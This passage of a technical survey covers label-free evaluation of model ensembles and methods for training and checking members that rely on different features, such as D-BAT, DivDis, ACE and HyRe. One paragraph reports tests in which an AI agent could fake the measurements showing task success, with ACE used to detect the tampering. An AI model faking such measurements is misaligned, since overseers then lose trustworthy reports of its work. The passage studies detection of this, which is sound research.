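because all three products equal $b_1b_2b_3b_4$. Suppose the fourth model is 80% accurate and errs independently of the others. If models 2 and 3 also err independently, all three products are 0.115. If they are wrong together on 15% of inputs, the last product rises to 0.288, and the mismatch shows that some errors are not independent.

The mismatch does not show which models share errors, because a high $c_{14}$ would raise the same product as a high $c_{23}$. Perhaps models 2 and 3 err independently and have accuracies of 97% and 82%, while models 1 and 4 share errors and have accuracies of 75% and 69%. Each combination of the four models' votes would still occur exactly as often.

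In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015), Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues apply this test to larger ensembles. For each pair of models, they add up the mismatches across the sets of four models that contain that pair. They then use the totals to sort the models into groups, assuming that the models in each group follow a hidden common source and so tend to repeat its mistakes.

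They tested the method on the DREAM challenge, in which programs from many laboratories look for cancer mutations in DNA. One dataset had 124 programs. When they compared the results with the true answers, they found that high totals reliably identified programs with strongly dependent errors. The next table shows the balanced error (one minus the balanced accuracy) on three datasets.

| Dataset | Average program | Best program | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Method with groups |
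|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 8.7% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Accounting for groups helped on all three datasets. On S2, the best single program still beat every combination, but an operator without labels could not have been certain which program was best.

### Two solutions, or many

Corrada-Emmanuel's algebraic evaluator uses more detailed information than pairwise agreement. For three models and two classes, it keeps eight counters, one for each possible combination of votes. Let $P$ be the share of photographs that show cows, and let $a_i$ and $a'_i$ be model $i$'s accuracies on cows and camels. If errors are independent, the share of photographs with the votes "cow, cow, camel" is

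$$P\,a_1a_2(1-a_3)+(1-P)(1-a'_1)(1-a'_2)\,a'_3$$

The other seven combinations give similar equations. Together they have exactly two solutions, one of which is correct if the errors are independent in the sample.

Shared errors can make the evaluator return an impossible answer, such as an imaginary number for the share of cows. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) uses a subtler warning, an irrational answer, which proves that the errors are correlated. In 1,000 photographs, the true share of cows must be a whole number of thousandths. The formula for this share contains a square root, which reduces to an ordinary fraction if the errors are independent but almost never does otherwise.

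This test is too sensitive to be very useful. Even if models err independently, their errors in any finite sample will probably coincide slightly more or less often than expected. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues therefore also compare the estimates from different trios of models. In the four-model example with shared errors, the estimate of model 1's accuracy is 75% from models 1, 2 and 3, but 90% from each of the other two trios that include model 1. The researchers conjecture that if all four trios give consistent estimates, the errors are uncorrelated.

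In experiments on three public datasets, Corrada-Emmanuel used warnings of correlated errors to discard trios of models. Estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes within about 1% of the true values, but even small correlations remained a problem.

The evaluator's two solutions are mirror images. If accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% fit the votes, so do accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% with the true labels reversed. The square-root formula has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of every $b_i$ leaves each product $b_ib_j$ unchanged. Jaffe and colleagues choose between the solutions by assuming that most models do better than guessing. Platanios and colleagues assume in their 2014 paper that all of them do.

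Assuming that models are right more often than wrong is usually reasonable, but it can fail under distribution shift. For example, three models that classify animals by background might be right on only 10%, 20% and 30% of a batch of photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. If their errors were otherwise independent, they would agree with each other as often as models that were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, and the operator would wrongly conclude that these were their accuracies.

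A more basic difficulty is that the same votes can fit many sets of true answers. Suppose four models classify photographs by the ground and make independent mistakes in recognising it. Their votes will pass every test of independence described above, and the estimated accuracies will correctly describe how well they recognise sand. But if the correct label depends on the animal, the models share an error on most photographs of cows on sand. The conjecture about consistent trios therefore cannot be true in general, because trios can be consistent when errors are independent for one set of answers, which may not be the set the operator cares about.

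### Alarms that need no labels

An operator can sometimes prove that a model performs badly without assuming anything about how the models' errors are related. Suppose two models label 100 photographs, each showing either a cow or a camel, and model 1 returns "cow" 90 times while model 2 returns it only 10 times. If 50 of the photographs show cows, model 2 can have recognised at most 10 of them, or 20%. Model 1 returned "camel" only 10 times, so it can have recognised at most 20% of the camels. If there are more than 50 cows, the limit for model 2 on cows falls, and if there are fewer, the limit for model 1 on camels falls. So however many cows there are, at least one model is right on no more than 20% of one class.

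Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this reasoning to build an alarm. The operator chooses an accuracy that every model should exceed on every class. A program then checks every way the correct labels could be divided among the classes, and raises an alarm if none of them would let every model meet the standard.

The paper's example uses 25 of MT-Bench's comparisons between chatbot answers, in which a judge can pick one answer or call a tie. One judge was a panel of the benchmark's authors and the other was GPT-4. The last row of the table shows one way the correct verdicts could be divided.

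| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Possible correct verdicts | 6 | 15 | 4 |

The paper reports that these verdicts prove that at least one judge is less than 50% accurate on some type of verdict. In a later paper, Corrada-Emmanuel puts the threshold at 46%. The published counts support neither figure. If the correct verdicts were those in the last row, the panel could be right on 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4, and GPT-4 on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4. Both judges would then be right at least two-thirds of the time on every type of verdict, which is compatible with their answers to the individual comparisons. No other division of the correct verdicts allows both to do better, so the alarm should sound only if the operator demands an accuracy of more than two-thirds.

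The alarm proves that at least one judge falls short, but it can't identify which one without the correct verdicts, which are unknown. Corrada-Emmanuel also compared the judges with verdicts based on human experts' votes, and each judge's accuracy was well below two-thirds on at least one type of comparison. The panel was right on only one of the four comparisons in which the experts preferred the first answer, and GPT-4's accuracy on ties was 14%, according to the paper.

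Totals can also hide disagreements. Two judges could each call 10 wins for the first answer and 10 ties, yet disagree on every comparison. Their totals would be consistent with both being perfect, but at least one judge would be wrong each time. An alarm that compares individual verdicts would detect this.

### A few labels

A person who recognises the cow on the beach can settle the disagreement at once. Reviewers can also find out which of two models is more accurate by labelling only the inputs on which the models disagree. With two classes, models that agree are either both right or both wrong, so labelling the other inputs would not show which model is better. If errors are independent, models 1 and 2 in the example disagree on 26% of inputs, and model 1 is right on 69% of these. A reviewer who labelled inputs at random would need to label about 385 to include 100 disagreements. Reviewers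 should still label some inputs on which the models agree, because only those can reveal shared errors.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating their labels as another judge's answers. If adding them sets off the alarm, either the reviewers or the models may be at fault.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, use a few labels to adjust how much each member of an ensemble counts. Their method, HyRe, starts with equal weights. If member $k$ makes $n_k$ errors on the labelled examples, its new weight is

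$$w_k=\frac{e^{-n_k}}{\sum_j e^{-n_j}}$$

Each additional error therefore divides a member's weight by about 2.7, relative to a member that was right.

If eight of an ensemble's ten models classify photographs by the background and two by the animal, a majority vote labels every cow on sand "camel". HyRe gives the two animal models 40% of the total weight after one labelled photograph of such a cow, 65% after two, which is enough to win the vote, and 97% after five. Labelled photographs of cows on grass would not change the weights, because all ten models get them right. HyRe can therefore request labels for inputs on which the models disagree, as query by committee does.

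Lee and colleagues mostly tested HyRe on reward models, which score chatbot answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. To save computation, the members share most of one network and differ mainly in small final parts. On RewardBench, a set of tests in which the model picks the better of two answers, a majority vote of the members was right 83.7% of the time. With HyRe, this rose to 83.9% after one labelled example per test, 85.7% after five and 87.7% after 40.

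HyRe's results on images were mixed. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, it reached an accuracy of 75.2% at the new hospital, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method that also ignored which hospital each training slide came from, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. HyRe beat further training of the network when only four or eight labelled slides were available, but further training did better with more labels. On four other datasets with natural distribution shifts, HyRe did not improve on an ordinary average of the members.

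Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting cannot help if no combination of members fits the new data. If all ten models classify animals by the ground they stand on, they all make the same errors on the labelled cows, and their weights stay equal. Labels can identify a model that classifies by the animal itself only if the ensemble already contains one.

### Facts about the answers

Known relationships between categories can also expose errors. Platanios and colleagues (2017) use the contradictions described earlier, between categories that exclude each other. If other evidence makes it fairly certain that a phrase names an animal, a classifier that labels it a city is probably wrong. They also use rules about categories that contain others, such as the rule that every cat is an animal. Their method estimates the error rates and true labels that best fit both these rules and the classifiers'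 agreement.

The rules can also distinguish models that are all good from models that are all bad. Suppose seven categories exclude each other, and a phrase belongs to one of them. Reversing every answer would put the phrase in the other six at once, which the rules forbid.

Platanios and colleagues tested this on 553,940 noun phrases from NELL, using six classifiers and seven categories, including birds, cities and rivers. Their estimates of the classifiers' error rates were wrong by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 24 points for estimates that treated the majority vote as the truth. The rules helped, but an error of 15 points is still large for an operator deciding whether to trust a model.

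A simple vote was sometimes more accurate than a more sophisticated estimate. In another test on NELL, without such rules, the Dawid–Skene method was off by 7.1 points and the majority vote by 0.5. On a dataset of brain scans, the Dawid–Skene method was slightly more accurate.

Even an image classifier that returns only one label per photograph can give contradictory labels across several photographs. If a video shows a cow walking from a meadow onto a beach and the background model's label changes from "cow" to "camel" on the way, the model must have been wrong at least once, because an animal doesn't change species. The operator can conclude this without a second model or a labelled example, as long as the video clearly shows the same animal throughout.

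## How can models be trained to rely on different features?

A deep ensemble can expose the background model's error on the beach cow only if one of its members relies on the animal. Training from different random starting weights produces members that rely on different features if those features are about equally easy to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data. When several features were equally simple, separate runs relied on different ones, and combining ten networks improved accuracy by about 20%. When one feature was simpler than the others, accuracy stayed at 75% with three, five or ten networks because all the members misclassified the same inputs.

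The same can happen with photographs. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, altered the Waterbirds dataset so that every water bird in the training pictures was on water and every land bird on land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ensemble of two ordinary networks scored 34.8%. Using a few newly labelled pictures to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network seems to have learned to rely on the bird.

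### Different data and training methods

Besides the starting weights, engineers can vary settings such as the learning rate, the architecture, the training objective and the training dataset. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image models that varied in these ways with a standard ResNet-50. Most comparisons included only models that were 74% to 78% accurate on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results. The more a model's training differed from ResNet-50's, the more often exactly one of the two was right about an image. Changing the starting weights had the smallest effect, and changing the dataset had the largest.

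The most different model was ALIGN, which had learned to match pictures from the web with the text around them. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but their combined predictions were 83.4% accurate. Combining two models seldom produces a correct label that neither of them gave, so ALIGN was probably right on at least about three in ten of ResNet-50's mistakes. Combining a model that was 82.9% accurate with weaker models, none more than 77.4% accurate, also raised accuracy, to as much as 86.7%.

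Different mistakes are only indirect evidence of different features. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues joined the internal representations of differently trained models, accuracy on another dataset rose only from 90.7% to 91.4%, which suggests that the features overlapped heavily. Engineers who vary the training data also cannot control which features change. If cows stand on grass in both training sets, both models may still learn to recognize cows by the grass.

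A more direct approach is to penalise members for responding to the same features. Damien Teney and colleagues did this by comparing how each member's output changes when the numbers that describe a picture change slightly. But when Lee, Yao and Finn tested their own version of this method on the altered Waterbirds pictures, it scored 33.4%, no better than the ordinary ensemble. Methods that compare the members' answers on unlabelled pictures have worked better.

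### Agreeing on old photographs, differing on new ones

Suppose engineers have labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and unlabelled photographs that also include cows on sand and camels on grass. The new combinations are called cue-conflict inputs, because the animal and the ground suggest different labels. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled inputs that are cue-conflict inputs. Engineers can train two models to label the labelled photographs correctly but disagree with each other on at least some of the unlabelled ones. Detectron used a similar search to raise an alarm about a deployed model, but here the aim is a second model that is useful in itself.

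Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a method of this kind called D-BAT. It trains the first member in the usual way, then trains a second with an extra penalty for agreeing with the first. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled photograph is

$$-\log\bigl(p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel})+p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\bigr)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two members' probabilities. If the first member gives "camel" 98% for the beach cow, the penalty is 3.24 if the second does the same and 0.04 if it gives "cow" 98%.

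Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, trains its members together. They share most of one network and differ only in their final parts. Its authors point out that a model can contradict another on every input and still use the same feature, by simply reversing the other's answers. DivDis therefore trains members to give statistically independent labels. Over the whole unlabelled set, one member's label should provide no information about the other's. The method measures any remaining connection by the mutual information:

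$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is how often the first member returns $a$ while the second returns $b$, $p_1(a)$ is how often the first returns $a$ overall, and $p_2(b)$ is how often the second returns $b$ overall. Another term penalizes a member for giving nearly every unlabelled input the same label.

The next table compares the two penalties when the first member is the background model and all four combinations of animal and ground are equally common. Every answer has 98% confidence.

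| Second member | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | D-BAT penalty | DivDis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the background model | cow | camel | camel | cow | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| Reverse of the background model | camel | cow | cow | camel | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Animal model | cow | camel | cow | camel | 1.64 | 0 |

DivDis gives the lower penalty to the animal model here, while D-BAT gives it to the useless reversed model. The reversed model also gets all the labelled photographs wrong, but how much this counts against it depends on the weight that engineers give the penalty. If the unlabelled set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal model disagrees with the background model on every photograph, so its D-BAT penalty falls to 0.04 and its DivDis penalty rises to 0.76.

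Both methods did well in their authors' tests. On the altered Waterbirds pictures, DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. D-BAT's most striking result was on handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in training but random colours in the test. An ordinary network was 12.3% accurate, and the better of D-BAT's two networks was 90.2% accurate. On Camelyon17's tissue slides, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled slides from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with slides from a different hospital. On pictures of household objects in several styles, D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model's accuracy.

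### Smiling faces and written words

Similar ideas developed in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If engineers train a system on videos of happy people, the goals "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit the training data. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI use the term "concept extrapolation" for correctly extending a goal or concept from a narrow training situation to new ones. They generate several rules that fit the data and then find out which one was intended, for example by asking a person. Leask and colleagues' tank detector demonstrated this approach.

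Aligned AI also released a benchmark called HappyFaces. In its labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written across them, and other faces have the word "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling ones with "HAPPY". From these, a method must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told in which unlabelled pictures the word and expression conflict. An average accuracy of 75% is easy to reach, because the familiar combinations make up half of the pictures, and a classifier that gets all of those right and guesses on the others will get half of the others right too.

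The benchmark rewards methods that work at low mix rates, because a method that needs fewer conflicts could detect an ambiguity sooner after release. Aligned AI's own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, whereas DivDis worked best at around 50%. But the benchmark has only two obvious features, and an operator would rarely know in advance how many rules fit the training data.

### Selective disagreement, step by step

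In 2025, Daniels and colleagues published ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which is designed for cases where conflicts may be rare. It trains members to disagree on a limited number of unlabelled inputs, choosing those on which they already disagree most. Engineers set this number through a lower bound on the mix rate.

Suppose a set of 100 unlabelled photographs contains 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, five cows on sand and five camels on grass. The engineers set the bound at 10%, split equally between the two ways in which two members can disagree. Training then works as follows:

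1. Both members learn to label the old photographs correctly. Because their starting weights differ, one may rely slightly more on the ground. Say member 1 gives the beach cow a 70% probability of being a camel, and member 2 gives it 55%.
2. For every new photograph, ACE computes the probability that member 1 returns "camel" and member 2 "cow". For the beach cow this is $0.70\times0.45$, or 0.32. For a camel on sand, to which the members give "camel" 98% and 97%, it is only $0.98\times0.03$, or 0.03.
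3. ACE selects the five photographs with the highest values, here the cows on sand. It does the same for the opposite disagreement, which selects the camels on grass.
4. It treats the selected disagreements as if they were correct labels. On the cows on sand, it trains member 1 towards "camel" and member 2 towards "cow". On the camels on grass, it does the reverse. The other 90 photographs create no pressure to disagree.
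5. It repeats the selection with the updated members.

As training continues, member 1 relies more on the ground and member 2 more on the animal. In practice, ACE makes the selection within each small batch of training examples. It raises the bound gradually from zero to avoid forcing many disagreements before the members have begun to differ.

If $A$ is the set of $k$ photographs selected for the first kind of disagreement, its part of the loss is

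$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in A}\bigl[-\log p_1(\text{camel}\mid x)-\log p_2(\text{cow}\mid x)\bigr]$$

The opposite disagreement adds a similar term. An animal model and a background model that are both completely certain can bring this loss to zero if there are at least as many conflicts of each kind as ACE selects. With a bound of 50%, ACE would need 50 disagreements from a set with only ten conflicts, so it would also train the models to disagree on ordinary cows and camels.

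| Method | What it rewards on unlabelled inputs | Mix rate at which the right pair of rules has the lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | disagreement on every input | 100% |
| DivDis | statistically independent labels | 50%, if the classes are balanced |
| ACE | confident disagreement on a set number of inputs | any rate at or above the bound |

Training may not find the right pair even when it has the lowest possible loss. Other pairs may do equally well.

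### How often the features must separate

Daniels and colleagues tested the three methods on six datasets in which the shortcut and the intended feature agreed on every labelled example. Three were artificial, such as digits joined to pictures of cars and trucks. The others were the altered Waterbirds pictures, faces in which hair colour correlated with gender, and pairs of sentences in which words such as "not" correlated with contradiction. They set the mix rate to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% and measured how well the members matched both features.

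All the methods did best near the mix rates they were designed for. ACE with a bound of 10% was best at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy dropped as conflicts became more common. With a bound of 50%, it was best at rates of 50% and above and did poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. D-BAT also did badly on some datasets at every rate, probably because neither feature was much simpler than the other. Its first member could then learn a mixture of the two, which left no clean feature for the second member to learn.

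Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already found the same sensitivity in D-BAT and DivDis. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mix rate. They also proved, for a simple problem with points on a plane, that D-BAT's second classifier becomes the exact reverse of the first when half of the unlabelled points contain a conflict, as the penalties in the cow and camel example would suggest.

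Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds dataset, whose training pictures include a few birds on the "wrong" background. The table shows the accuracy of the member that best matched each feature. The last column shows its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
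| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage over DivDis is its much better background classifier. Their bird classifiers performed similarly, given how much results varied between runs. D-BAT's failure may have a lot to do with its settings, because Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% accuracy on Waterbirds using their own settings.

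An operator would have to choose ACE's bound without knowing the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many values and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This worked well on the artificial datasets and moderately well on the others, but the researchers had used test results to decide how much worsening to accept. ACE also has one version for datasets where both kinds of conflict are equally common and another for datasets where they are not, and the choice of version made a large difference. In the face dataset, one kind was 49 times as common as the other. Aligned AI partly funded the research, and Armstrong and Gorman co-wrote the paper.

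The team also applied ACE to language models that had to detect tampering. In these tests, an AI agent could fake the measurements meant to show whether it had done its task. About 10% of the apparent successes were fake, so "the task succeeded" and "the measurements look good" rarely conflicted. ACE beat DivDis on both datasets. A specialised method that looks for contradictions between measurements did best, although ACE came within 1% of it on one dataset. ACE did not need those contradictions, which might help if an agent learned to tamper without leaving any.

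### Disagreement about the wrong thing

All three methods need unlabelled inputs in which one feature appears without the other. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the thin drain that doctors use to treat them, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead. To train a second member that detects the collapsed lung, a hospital would need unlabelled X-rays of untreated patients, or of patients who still have a drain after the lung has recovered. If every new X-ray shows both or neither, no loss based on disagreement can distinguish the two features. An operator may receive the necessary inputs only after release, when the deployed model is already making mistakes on them.

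*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a method that needs no new inputs. During training, it blurs about 30% of the images at random and trains the ensemble's members to label the sharp images correctly and to give different probabilities from one another on the blurred ones. The method is meant to detect unfamiliar satellite and aerial images. It would be less suitable for separating animals from backgrounds, because a blurred photo of a cow on grass still shows the two together.

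A second member could also use the ground in every photograph and reverse its answer whenever the photograph is blurred. It would fit all the sharp photographs and disagree on all the blurred ones without using the animal at all. A new camera or a different time of year could play the same role as blurring. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT can fail in this way if telling the two sets of inputs apart is easier than learning another feature. ACE reduces the pressure to find such rules by demanding fewer disagreements, but Daniels and colleagues list the same weakness among its limitations.

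The second rule that emerges also depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. By changing only the unlabelled data, they could reverse which of two architectures learned the intended feature and which did no better than guessing. Training more than two members brought no meaningful improvement. They assumed that someone would always pick the best member, so these failures came from training rather than selection.

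### Members that only look different

Training members together creates another way to produce disagreement without different features. Suppose two networks both correctly predict a temperature of 10 degrees. If one shifts its prediction to 15 and the other to 5, their average is still 10. For squared error,

$$\text{error of the average}=\text{average error of the members}-\text{diversity}$$

where diversity is the variance of the members' predictions around their average. The shift raises both terms on the right from 0 to 25, so the error of the average stays at zero. A training loss that depends only on the average does nothing to prevent it. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, call this effect learner collusion.

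Researchers trained ensembles on ImageNet to minimise either each member's own loss or the loss of the members' average. Training for the average gave worse results with all eight architectures tested. Five copies of ResNet-18 reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained for their average. In further tests on tables of numerical data, diversity rose sharply under joint training, but subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half of that diversity. Removing some members at random did far more damage than in a separately trained ensemble, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled out.

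DivDis and ACE train the members of an ensemble together and require every member to label the old data correctly. Training cannot penalise wrong answers on the unlabelled inputs, because their true labels are missing, so members can disagree there simply by answering wrongly. A high disagreement rate on these inputs is therefore weak evidence that training has succeeded, and engineers still have to check which features the members use.

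### Finding truth among more obvious features

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied ways to get a language model to distinguish true statements from false ones without labelled examples of the task. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. But a probe may pick up some other property of the statements that the model represents more strongly than truth. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, tested whether ensembles could avoid this problem.

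The ensembles contained 128 or 256 probes. Some probes used random directions in activation space, and others used the directions in which the activations for "yes" and "no" answers differed most. In one version, the team added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the rest of the ensemble on at least half the examples. In another, the team gave more weight to probes that did well on an easy labelled task, judging which of two numbers was larger.

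One test asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Only the ensembles that used the directions of greatest difference avoided this. On a second dataset, which asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the ensembles failed too. Their answers matched the comments' general toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Both prompts clearly stated the intended question.

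These probes were not trained to disagree, so the results do not directly test D-BAT, DivDis or ACE, but they show that having many different members is not enough if the method for combining them favours the wrong feature. When most probes respond to political leaning, reversing those that disagree with the majority can strengthen that feature. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they had no correct labels to check the answers.

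## How can one check that models rely on different features?

Engineers cannot tell whether the models in an ensemble have learned to use different features, as they were trained to, from the models' answers alone. The animal model and the background model use different features but agree on every ordinary photograph. Models that use the same feature can also disagree often. For example, two models might both ignore the animal and measure how much of the ground is sand, but one answers "camel" if the share is above 30% and the other only if it is above 70%. They would disagree on every photograph with a share between those two thresholds.

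| Photograph of a cow | Sand | Threshold of 30% | Threshold of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 5% | cow | cow |
| Dry pasture | 40% | camel | cow |
| Grassy dunes | 60% | camel | cow |
| Beach | 95% | camel | camel |

These two disagree on half of the photographs although they use the same feature, and both get the cow on the beach wrong. Whitaker and Whitley (2023) similarly point out in *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* that a group of random models can get a very high diversity score when the score is computed from outputs, while a group of perfect models has no disagreement.

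In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define reliance on features by how changes to the input affect a model's loss. A model is invariant to a change if the change does not raise its loss, and two models are "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same changes. Replacing the grass with sand changes the background model's answers but not the animal model's, so these two are dissimilar.

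### Editing the input

The most direct test is to make such a change and see what happens. Lubana and colleagues did this with pictures they could edit exactly. They added a tiny box to CIFAR-10 photographs, positioned according to the class, and trained a ResNet-18 on a set in which 60% of the pictures had the box. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes, as an engineer might to remove a shortcut.

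| Test pictures | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% |
| Box in the correct position, photograph replaced | 83.4% |

The last two rows show that the network still mostly followed the box when there was one. An engineer who saw only the first row might conclude that the network had learned to recognise the objects.

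Natural photographs are harder to edit cleanly. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment with cue-conflict images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the shape, and convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet) mostly named the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

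Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in these images also included colour and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The design itself is also a problem, because a network forced to choose between two cues may pick the more conspicuous one, even if it depends more on the other in ordinary images.

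Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid for the overall outline and a finer one for local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of that on the unaltered pictures, for 800 pictures in 16 categories.

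| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture, but the edits were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference in strength may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could impair a network's performance for reasons unrelated to shape.

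The table is also useful for choosing members of an ensemble. The vision transformer and the modern ResNet-50 have nearly the same profile despite their very different designs, while the two ResNet-50s share a design but have clearly different profiles. A different architecture is therefore weak evidence of different features. The results also do not carry over from one type of image to another. In further tests, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture.

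An edited input can only test a feature that someone has thought of. For example, engineers who edit an image to put sand under a cow already suspect that the model uses the ground to recognize cows.

### Comparing heat maps

An attribution map marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a model's answer, so one can compare models without first suspecting a particular feature. Grad-CAM, a common method, adds up the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each by how strongly it raises the score of the chosen class. If one model's map highlights the cow in a picture of a cow on sand and another's highlights the sand, the two models appear to rely on different features.

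Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, used Grad-CAM to check an ensemble that they had trained to be diverse. In their method, all members share the last layer, and training pushes apart the internal numbers that they feed into it. To compare two members on a picture, the team computed

$$s=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,m'_i}{\lVert m\rVert\,\lVert m'\rVert}$$

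where $m_i$ and $m'_i$ are the two maps' values at place $i$. Suppose a map covers only two regions, the animal and the ground. Two maps with the values (3, 1) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of 0.6.

The maps were less similar than those of an ordinary deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on corrupted versions of each. For a male lion, they covered both the mane and the face. Yet accuracy improved little. It rose from 82.3% to 82.9% on CIFAR-100 with ten members and stayed at 78.0% on ImageNet with five. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, it rose from 40.9% to 42.4% in a single run. Either the features differed less than the maps suggest, or using different features helped little on these tests.

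A map shows which part of a picture a model relies on, but not which feature of that part. The maps of two ensemble members may both highlight a cow's flank, even though one member relies on its outline and the other on its colour. Maps can also differ because the picture is ambiguous. Whitaker's *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) compares maps over 50,000 ImageNet pictures. In one example, which contains both a dog and a cat, the maps of two snapshots from one training run highlight the dog, while those of two pruned networks cover both animals.

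Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and seeing whether the map changes. Grad-CAM passed the test, but maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, stayed much the same. Two models compared using guided backpropagation could therefore look alike regardless of what they had learned.

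Whitaker and Whitley compared individual units instead of maps. For each unit, they generated the image that activates it most strongly, compressed the image into a short string of bits, and counted the bits that differed between two networks. This requires networks that descend from the same parent, so that each unit has a counterpart in the other network. By this measure, networks made by pruning opposite halves of the parent's weights differed more than snapshots from one training run. But a pattern that disappears from one unit may have moved to another, in which case the network as a whole still has the same features.

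### Comparing internal representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers, and it does not need matching units. Give the same pictures to two networks and write their internal numbers in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per picture and the average of each column subtracted. In its simplest form,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

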